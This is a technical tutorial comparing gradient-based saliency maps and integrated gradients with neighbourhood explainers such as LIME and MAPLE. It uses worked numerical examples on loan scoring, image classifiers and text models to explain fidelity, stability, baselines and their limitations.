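# Gradient saliency maps and neighbourhood explainers such as LIME and MAPLE: two kinds of local explanation

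## What a local explanation is meant to tell us

A machine-learning model turns a description of a case, such as a loan application, into a number, such as the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A local explanation shows how each part of the description affects that number at or near one particular case, not across all cases. There are two standard ways to produce one. One is to differentiate the model's output with respect to its input, which for an image classifier yields a saliency map. The other is to collect the model's outputs at many nearby inputs and fit a simple model to them, as LIME and MAPLE do.

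Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) motivate *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* with an example in which a machine-learning system rejects Bob's loan application. They suggest that a good local explanation would help Bob understand how to improve his application and get the loan.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm could not meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Austrian court could, however, accept an account of the extent to which a variation in the customer's personal data would have led to a different result.

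A local explanation describes how a model's output would change if a particular input changed slightly. This may not tell a rejected loan applicant what would get them a different result. An applicant far below the lender's threshold may need a large change, and the explanation may not hold for changes that large.

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018), the paper that introduced MAPLE, distinguishes this local question from two others: which training examples most resemble the case or influenced the prediction, and what patterns underlie the model's behaviour overall. It also points out that the local question is causal, and that causal questions are usually hard. This one is tractable because it concerns the model's response rather than the world, so anyone who can run the model can change the input and watch the output. If Bob's explanation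 gives income a large positive effect, the model's output rises when the income field rises. The explanation doesn't show whether richer applicants actually repay more often.

### The model, its output and its gradient

Write f for the model, x for an input and d for the number of features, the separate quantities that make up the input. Suppose Bob's lender uses two features, income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and computes

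f(x) = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1.

Bob earns 30 and owes 20, so f(x) = 60 − 60 − 1 = −1, and the lender approves only scores above zero. This f is a linear function, meaning a sum of features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, plus a constant. Such a model needs no explainer, because its weights already show how the score changes with each feature. An extra thousand euros of income adds 2 to the score and an extra thousand of debt subtracts 3, for every applicant. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) attribute this interpretability to three properties: the features correspond to measured quantities, each weight gives a signed contribution, and the contributions add up.

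Most models in use are not linear, and for them the derivative replaces the weight. The derivative of f with respect to income is the rate at which the output changes per unit of income while everything else stays fixed. The input gradient is the list of all d such derivatives at one input. It is (2, −3) everywhere for the lender's linear model, but it varies from place to place for a curved function. There, it predicts the change in output exactly only for vanishingly small steps. For example, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, but moving from 3 to 4 raises the function by 7.

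The size of a gradient entry also depends on the unit. If the lender had recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the weight on income would be 0.002 instead of 2, but every decision would be the same. In a longer version of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2020) therefore use features rescaled to mean zero and variance one, so that a weight estimates the effect of moving a feature by one standard deviation.

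A local explanation also depends on which output is being explained. A classifier typically computes one unbounded score per class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes. If Bob's −1 is the logit for "approve" and the logit for "refuse" is fixed at 0, his probability of approval is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or about 0.27. The gradient of that probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by P(1 − P), or about (0.39, −0.59). An applicant with the same debt who earns 33 has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.993. The gradient of her probability is only about (0.013, −0.020), some thirty times smaller than Bob's, but the gradient of her logit is still (2, −3). It is therefore correct both that a small change in income hardly affects her probability and that it affects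 her logit as much as it affects Bob's.

Published methods differ on whether to explain a class's probability or its logit. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines an explanation as the gradient of the class probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), the source of the saliency maps discussed here, uses the logit. Simonyan and colleagues justify this choice for a companion technique, which generates a typical image of a class, by noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Plumb and colleagues explain each logit of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, but they explain probabilities when comparing their method with a rival whose software outputs probabilities. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore disagree even when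 they come from the same explainer, because one explains the probability and the other the logit.

### What an explainer returns

An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare it to a summary statistic, because it reduces a complicated function to a short vector much as a mean reduces a large dataset to one number. Their definition lets the result depend on the function, a particular point and a probability distribution over inputs, and their examples include the derivative and LIME. LIME requires the distribution, which the derivative does not use.

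They also complain that many methods are meant to show which features are "important" to a prediction but return very different answers, so the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. The local question is narrower, and a sceptic can check its answer by running the model again.

An explanation can be a small function g, usually linear, that takes an input and predicts what f would output there. It can also be a list of d numbers, one per feature, with larger numbers marking more influential features. Plumb and colleagues tie the choice between these forms to the kind of feature. They call a feature semantic if people can reason about it and understand what a change in its value means, as with income or the concentration of a chemical. Predicting the output for a changed input is useful with such features, because Bob knows what it is to earn two thousand euros more.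 A single pixel is usually not semantic. Nobody can attach a meaning to making pixel 4,017 of a photograph slightly brighter, so on this view there is no point in explaining how the output changes as a result. An explanation can still show which parts of the image influenced the prediction, and a list of d numbers is enough for that.

The argument is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not make the pairing necessary. A linear g is little more than d weights and a constant, and combining a gradient with the output at x gives a predictive function. Plumb and colleagues note an exception in scientific imaging, where processing can give each pixel value a precise meaning. In the longer version, they concede that one could also use lists of influence for semantic features, but add that these answer a different question from explanations that approximate the model.

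A local explanation can be a predictive function even when the inputs are images. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes an image by the presence or absence of patches of similar pixels. A person can understand what it means to grey out a patch, and LIME's linear function predicts how doing so affects the model's output.

### Differentiating at a point or sampling around it

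Gradient explainers build the explanation from the input gradient, which is the model's slope at x, and ignore the model's outputs elsewhere. According to Baehrens and colleagues, the sign of each entry shows whether the prediction would rise or fall if that feature increased locally, and the absolute value shows by how much. The method requires a model with a usable derivative, which neural networks generally have. It doesn't suit a random forest, which averages many decision trees, because the forest's output is piecewise constant and its slope is zero almost everywhere. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and the user has no setting for examining a larger one.

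Neighbourhood explainers replace the single point with a neighbourhood, a probability distribution over inputs near x. They fit a simple model, the surrogate, to f's outputs over that distribution and present it as the explanation. LIME generates altered copies of the input and gives the closer ones more weight, while MAPLE learns from data which training points should count as close. Neither needs access to the inside of the model, so both can explain a random forest. Both require a decision about how wide the neighbourhood should be. This is arguably a benefit for Bob, since no applicant can change his income by an infinitesimal amount, and a neighbourhood a few thousand euros wide covers changes he might make. But different widths can yield different explanations of the same refusal, and the model does not determine which width is right.

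Plumb and colleagues use this division when they compare methods for training explainable models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, make nearly the same division, between saliency and perturbation approaches. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use three categories, perturbation, gradient and linear-approximation methods, and note that LIME fits two of them.

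### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is the accuracy with which an explanation predicts the model's outputs. Plumb and colleagues define neighbourhood fidelity as

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn from Nₓ,

where Nₓ is the neighbourhood of x and E denotes the average over it. Point fidelity is the same squared error at x alone. Both are errors, so lower is better, in spite of the name.

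In the example of Bob's lender, suppose the neighbourhood consists of four equally likely inputs, in which either income or debt goes up or down by one thousand euros. Surrogate A always returns −1, so both its weights are zero. Surrogate B has weights 2 and −2 and a constant of −21, so it has the right weight for income but understates the effect of debt.

| Income, debt | f | Surrogate A | Squared error | Surrogate B | Squared error |
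|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 (Bob) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 31, 20 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 29, 20 | −3 | −1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 30, 21 | −4 | −1 | 9 | −3 | 1 |
| 30, 19 | 2 | −1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Both surrogates have a perfect point fidelity of 0, but their neighbourhood fidelities are 6.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Surrogate A is a small version of a counterexample in the MAPLE paper, where Plumb and colleagues show that an explanation can match the model exactly at x while giving every feature a weight of zero. Bob would infer from it that nothing he does makes any difference. Plumb and colleagues conclude that error at x alone is a poor test, although both versions of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* still report point fidelity because earlier work had used it. A report of neighbourhood fidelity also has to state the neighbourhood, because surrogate A's error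 quadruples to 26 when the steps are two thousand euros instead of one thousand.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation which claims to hold around a point should remain roughly constant in its vicinity. If Bob and a near-identical applicant receive conflicting accounts of near-identical refusals, neither has much reason to act on what he hears. With e(x, f) for the explanation at x, Plumb and colleagues measure

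S(f, e, Nₓ) = E[‖e(x, f) − e(x′, f)‖²], with x′ drawn from Nₓ,

which is the average squared distance between the explanation at x and the explanations at its neighbours. Lower is again better. The measure applies to a plain list of numbers, which is why they rely on it for images, where they consider fidelity inappropriate.

For the lender's logit, the gradient is (2, −3) at Bob and at all four neighbours, so S = 0. The gradient of the probability varies, and the squared distances between the neighbours' gradients and Bob's are, in table order, 0, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.11. S is their average, about 0.21.

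Plumb and colleagues cite a measure proposed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that is stricter in one respect. It divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs, and takes the largest such ratio near x instead of an average. Over the same four neighbours, the largest ratio is about 0.65, from the applicant with an extra thousand euros of debt. The maximum depends only on the worst neighbour, which an average can hide among many good ones. Neither measure can detect an explanation that is constant and wrong. An explainer that returned (0, 0) for every applicant would have a perfect stability of 0 under both.

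## What a saliency map computes

Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of a class probability to explain the classifiers of the 2000s, before anyone applied input gradients to deep image networks. With more than two classes, they differentiate the probability that the input does not belong to the class the model chose, so a positive entry in the gradient means that raising the corresponding feature makes the chosen class less likely.

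Many classifiers of the time did not output a differentiable probability. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier takes a vote among the k training examples closest to the input, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful slope. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary, outputs a smooth score, but Baehrens and colleagues show that the slope of this score can point the wrong way. With a common choice of settings, the score approaches zero far from the training data. It therefore falls as one moves outward from a cluster of positive examples, even when no negative examples lie in that direction.

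Their remedy was to imitate the classifier with a smooth stand-in built from Parzen windows, a standard way to estimate a density from examples. They placed a Gaussian bump k on every training point xᵢ and estimated the probability of class c at x as

P(c | x) = [sum of k(x − xᵢ) over the points in class c] / [sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all points],

where the classifier's own labels decide which points belong to class c. They chose the width of the bumps so that the stand-in disagreed with the classifier as rarely as possible, and then differentiated the stand-in. Under this scheme two classifiers that assign the same labels get the same explanation, whatever happens inside them. The scheme also means that the gradient approach had, from the start, a version with a width to choose, much as neighbourhood explainers do.

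In one experiment, a nearest-neighbours classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. According to the explanations, smaller petals distinguished *Iris setosa* from *versicolor*, while larger petals distinguished *Iris virginica* from it. A single importance score for petal size, computed over the whole dataset, would not have shown this difference.

A larger experiment used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Baehrens and colleagues computed the gradient for 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their average entry. Nine of the ten substructures already known to be toxic came near the top, at an average rank of 19, and five known to have the opposite effect came near the bottom, at an average rank of 138. Epoxides, one of the toxic groups, had positive gradients in most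 compounds. In steroids, however, their gradients were slightly negative, consistent with an established finding that steroids are immune to them. These results depend on the model having learned the chemistry as well as on the gradient revealing it, but they are unlikely to have occurred by chance.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks in 2013. They started from a linear model, in which the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, so near a given image they replaced it with its tangent approximation, the linear function that has the same value and gradient there. The weights of that function are the entries of the input gradient. The pixels with the largest entries need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object.

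### From a class score to a picture

The user first chooses a class. Simonyan and colleagues explained the highest-scoring one, but the method works for any of the thousand classes in their network, and each class has its own map. The network then runs forward on the image and stores the intermediate values of every layer. Back-propagation, which also supplies the derivatives for training, then works back from the class score to the pixels, applying the chain rule at each layer.

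A network with two grey pixels and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and let

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), score = 3h₁ + 4h₂.

Image networks commonly use the function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU. The forward run gives h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0 and a score of 2.4. The backward run starts with the derivatives of the score, which are 3 with respect to h₁ and 4 with respect to h₂. But h₂ is inactive because x₂ − x₁ is negative. A tiny change in either pixel leaves it at zero, so h₂ contributes nothing to the input gradient. The derivatives through h₁ are 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂, so the input gradient is (6, −3).

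A saliency map takes little computation because one backward pass gives the whole gradient, however many pixels there are. Zhang and colleagues point out that altering d features one at a time would take at least d runs of the model.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) objects that an inactive ReLU can still carry information, even though its gradient is zero. In the example, raising x₂ from 0.2 to 0.7 switches h₂ on and brings the score to 1.7, but the gradient predicts 0.9 because it omits h₂.

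Simonyan and colleagues then take absolute values, so (6, −3) becomes (6, 3) and the map no longer shows that brightening x₂ would lower the score. Whether the sign is useful depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) recommend keeping it for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive entry is evidence for the digit. They found absolute values clearer for photographs, possibly because the sign there depends on the background. The gradients for a ball, for example, are negative if it is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one.

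A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value. A pixel with derivatives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and another with (0.2, −0.9, 0.3) both get 0.9, although brightening all three channels by the same small amount t would change the score by 2.7t at the first pixel and by −0.4t at the second. The map also doesn't show which colour the value came from.

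Displaying the map as a picture means converting its numbers to brightness, usually by scaling the largest value to white. This discards the overall scale, so the map can look as vivid for an image the model hardly responds to as for one it responds to strongly. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that these pixels can leave the picture almost entirely black, and suggest capping values at the 99th percentile. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

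### Differentiating a probability instead of a logit

With two classes and one logit fixed, as in Bob's case, the gradient of the probability is a multiple of the gradient of the logit. Once a display has discarded the scale, the two maps are identical. With more classes they can differ completely. Write z_c for the logit of class c and P_c for its probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a formula that one can rearrange as

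∂P_c/∂x = P_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ Pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x).

The gradient of class c's probability with respect to a pixel depends on how much more the pixel raises the logit of c than it raises the logits of all classes on average, weighted by probability. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for gazelle, 0.3 for zebra and 0.1 for car, and consider three of the photograph's pixels.

| Pixel | Gradient of gazelle logit | Gradient of zebra logit | Gradient of car logit | Gradient of gazelle probability |
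|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Horn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Stripe | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.36 |

A saliency map of the gazelle logit is brightest at the grass and blank at the stripe, while the reverse is true for a map of the gazelle probability. Both maps are correct. The grass raises every logit equally, which leaves the gazelle's probability unchanged. The stripe lowers the gazelle's probability only by raising the zebra's logit.

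Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability. They argue that training adjusts a network according to the probability of the correct class, and that networks with the same probabilities can have different logit gradients. They make an exception for methods that suffer when the gradient vanishes, because the gradient of a probability vanishes when the network is nearly certain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reaches a similar formula for Grad-CAM, a related method that builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late layer of the network. It adds that heatmaps of logits can highlight regions that belong to other classes.

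By contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits. The disagreement partly reflects different purposes. Explaining the probability is better for learning why the network preferred gazelle to zebra, while explaining the logit is better for learning the evidence for gazelle alone.

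### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes. People often read it as a measure of contribution, the share of the output that a feature accounts for. The two can rank features in opposite orders even in a linear model. Take

f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ at x = (0.1, 50).

At the input (0.1, 50), the gradient is (3, 0.1), so the output is thirty times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But x₁ contributes only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the output of 5.3, while x₂ contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5. The explanation known as gradient times input consists of these products, (0.3, 5), and so ranks x₂ first.

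*Not Just a Black Box* interprets gradient times input as an estimate, based on the tangent approximation, of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction, calling the plain gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one. A global attribution in this sense still concerns a single prediction, but it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature's absence.

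Unlike the gradient, the product of the gradient and the input does not depend on the input's unit, but it does depend on where the scale has its zero. With x₂ recorded in hundreds, the product would be 0.5 × 10, which is still 5. If x₂ were recorded as a difference from 50, its value and the product would both be 0, although the model would compute the same outputs. Smilkov and colleagues give an equivalent example for images. If black is coded as 0, a map that multiplies by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the ball is the reason for the prediction. The product also tends to look sharper than the gradient, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

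Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use the linear case to criticise saliency maps in general. A linear robin detector has the same gradient everywhere, so it would produce the same map for every photograph, with or without a robin. They conclude that such a map cannot show what is salient in any of the photographs. They think the problem is smaller in a deep network but still present, and they suggest that it explains why saliency maps often respond strongly in irrelevant parts of an image.

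An alternative to differentiating the score with respect to the pixels is to multiply each pixel by a mask value m, which runs from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), and differentiate with respect to the mask. At m = 1 the result is gradient times input, which, unlike the gradient alone, varies between images even for a linear model.

The objection is a good reason not to read the map as a picture of where the robin is. It doesn't show that the gradient is wrong, because the gradient describes the effect of changing the input, not the effect of what the input already contains. Bob's lender uses a linear model, so the gradient should give every applicant the same explanation.

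Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the same distinction with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A sensitivity map may highlight the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the rooster score. Baehrens and colleagues had already seen this effect with handwritten digits, where the explanation for a "2" marked the missing strokes that would have turned it into an "8", and they treated it as informative.

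Samek and colleagues also tested explanations by replacing patches of 5,040 photographs with random values, starting with the patches that an explanation ranked highest. The class score fell faster when the ranking came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels, than when it came from the gradient. This is good evidence that the gradient is a poor guide to what supports a prediction, but weaker evidence about sensitivity, because overwriting a patch of 81 pixels is a much larger change than the gradient describes.

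Saliency maps do carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object, used colour to extend the region, and drew a box around it. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes. The colour step also helped locate the objects, so the error rate doesn't measure the map's contribution alone.

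### Saturation and integrated gradients

Multiplying by the input does not help where the gradient itself is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with a function of one feature,

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the output is 1. The gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the feature is the only one there is, and setting it to 0 would bring the output down to 0. The function has saturated: the feature has already had its full effect, so a little more or less of it makes no difference.

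The zero gradient correctly shows that a small change in x, such as from 2 to 1.9, does not affect the output, but it does not explain why the output is 1 rather than 0. Baehrens and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem at the centre of a cluster, where the class probability peaks and its gradient vanishes. They proposed using second derivatives there, which give the relevant direction but not a sign, and acknowledged that no method of this kind works where the function is completely flat.

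Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, collects slopes along the way from a baseline to the input. With b for the baseline, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope in feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example with b = 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at finitely many points. Four are enough here, because the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average 0.5. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually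 brought the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. The rate at which f changes along the line is the sum, over all features, of each slope times the distance that feature travels, and adding up this rate over the whole line gives the total change in f. If the computed scores don't add up to f(x) − f(b), the computation used too few points. Gradient times input doesn't guarantee completeness. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and multiplying it by the input gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 2 although the output is 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½.

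Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to show how much the baseline matters. With a baseline of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (0, 1) for the same model and prediction. Because x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input, all the credit goes to x₂.

In Bob's case, choosing a baseline would mean choosing whom to compare him with. If the baseline is an applicant who earns 40 and owes 20, whose score is 19, integrated gradients attributes −20 to income and 0 to debt. If it is an applicant who earns 30 and owes 10, whose score is 29, the method attributes 0 to income and −30 to debt. The gradient is (2, −3) in both cases because it involves no other applicant. It describes the effect of changing Bob's features, whereas integrated gradients explains why his score differs from another applicant's. Bob may want to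 know the latter, but someone has to choose the applicant to compare him with.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image. A black pixel then receives a score of zero because it already equals its baseline, so the problem with the black ball returns. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including the average image and an average over many baselines drawn from the data, and each represents absence differently. They also point out that the straight line from an artificial baseline can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradient. Other paths from b to x also satisfy completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable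 roles and equal values.

### What the gradient means for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens are discrete, so the model's output f cannot be differentiated with respect to them. But the model's first step is to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training, and every later step is differentiable. A saliency map therefore uses the gradient of f with respect to the embeddings. The output f is usually the logit or log-probability of a particular next token. For a longer response, f can be the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

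Each token then has one derivative for each number in its embedding, and these must be reduced to a single score. Suppose a token has the embedding (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient there is (0.2, 0.6). The length of the gradient, about 0.63, measures sensitivity but has no sign. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds the products, giving 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. This is an estimate that the token lowers the output by 0.5 compared with an embedding of zeros. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares attribution methods on six language models, including gradient times input with a log-probability as the output. It also includes occlusion, which masks tokens and measures the change in the output, without needing access to the model's gradients.

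A small step away from a token's embedding usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token, so the gradient for text describes changes that no writer can make. The changes a writer can make, such as deleting or replacing a word, are large jumps. This makes integrated gradients attractive for text, but it also makes the baseline hard to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of zeros. They admitted that this is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limiting case of an unimportant word. With this baseline, they found that a network for classifying questions had learned to associate the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

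*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects the zero baseline for autoregressive models, the usual kind, which predict each token from those before it. Such a model never learns to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information. The paper's own model is trained to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the embedding of its mask token is a learned representation of missing information and serves as the baseline. This choice is better founded than zero, but it fixes only the start of the path. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at blends of the mask and token embeddings, which the model never sees in training.

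Researchers now use gradient attribution on language models both for explanation and as a component of other methods. *GrAInS* (2025) uses it to find the most influential tokens in a prompt, then builds steering vectors from those tokens. Steering vectors are added to the model's internal activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions, both for text-only models and for models that also take images.

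Integrated gradients has also become a standard baseline. *DMDIntel* (2026) tested it on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, by blanking out the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much the model's accuracy dropped. The drop was large because integrated gradients picked out explicit slurs and similar keywords, but the method tended to miss words whose importance depended on context.

Long responses are also harder to attribute. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that an autoregressive model produces one token at a time, so attribution has to cover many steps, and noise can build up over them. Its method combines gradients with attention, the weights by which the model mixes information between tokens.

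*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds curvature, which is how the gradient itself changes as the embeddings change. It derives an expression for the error in using the gradient alone to predict the effect of revealing a group of masked tokens. Because that prediction adds up the tokens' separate effects, it works well when the tokens interact little but badly for a phrase such as "not bad", in which the effect of each word depends on the other.

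## How LIME and MAPLE explain a prediction from its neighbourhood

LIME explains a prediction by making large changes to the input, such as deleting a word, whereas MAPLE uses the model's outputs at real training points.

### LIME's algorithm

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 has five steps:

1. Divide the input into interpretable components, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which components are present.
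2. Make N altered copies of the input by switching components off at random.
3. Run the model on each copy z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on its closeness to x.
5. Fit a linear surrogate g(z′) with at most K non-zero coefficients to the recorded outputs, and present those coefficients as the explanation.

As a formula, the explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

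where G is the family of permitted surrogates, L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear surrogates,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the copies, D is a distance (such as cosine distance for text), and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from x. Ω is zero if the surrogate has K or fewer non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit.

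Finding the best K components exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fit the chosen components by least squares. By default, the current LIME package instead adds components one at a time if K is six or less. Otherwise, it fits all the components at once and keeps the K with the largest coefficients. It then fits the chosen components by ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient slightly.

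The two-word review "not bad" is a small example. Suppose a classifier returns the following probabilities that the review is positive. For simplicity, suppose also that all four copies have equal weight.

| Copy | Model's output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The best linear surrogate has a constant of 0.3, a coefficient of 0.3 for "not" and a coefficient of 0 for "bad". Deleting "bad" lowers the output by 0.4 if "not" is present and raises it by 0.4 if "not" is absent, so the two effects cancel. Someone who saw only the coefficients would conclude that "bad" makes no difference.

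The surrogate is wrong by 0.2 on every copy, which is a warning sign. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's fit on the samples and showing it to the user. The LIME package returns an R² score, the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Here it would be 0.36.

A good fit also depends on the choice of components. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain this prediction, because the tone covers the whole picture.

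Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew, namely logistic regressions and decision trees trained on book and DVD reviews so that each model used at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. The gradient explainer of Baehrens and colleagues recovered far fewer, but Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to its Parzen approximation of the classifiers, which was probably poor. The result is therefore good evidence for LIME on simple text models but weak evidence about gradients taken from the model itself.

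### What a coefficient means for images, text and tables

For images, the components are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analyse the package's default settings. LIME switches each superpixel off with probability one half and fills it with its own mean colour. It makes 1,000 copies this way, and users typically look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that with many copies, and a σ large enough to make the weights nearly equal, the coefficient of superpixel j approaches

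2 × (E[f | j is present] − E[f]).

Each superpixel is present in half the copies, so this equals the model's average output with the superpixel minus its average output without it. About half of the other superpixels are also missing from these copies, so the result can differ greatly from the effect of removing one superpixel from the original photograph. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and LIME fills missing superpixels with black. If the shape lies across three superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/4, because the other two are both present in only a quarter of the copies. But removing any one of the three from the original photograph would lower the output from 1 to 0.

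By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour. This does not change a superpixel of perfectly uniform colour, so its coefficient is zero however much the model relies on it. If the black ball that gradient times input cannot highlight forms a single superpixel, LIME cannot highlight it either.

Even so, explanations built from superpixels can reveal a serious fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME was well suited to showing this fault because snow occupies a definite region of the picture.

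For text, the components are the distinct words, and switching a word off deletes all its occurrences. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the package first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which words. Copies missing nearly all their words are therefore as common as copies missing one or two. A copy's weight depends only on the share of words deleted. With the default σ of 0.25, a copy that keeps half its words has a weight of 0.50, compared with 1 for the original, and a copy that keeps a tenth has a weight of 0.02.

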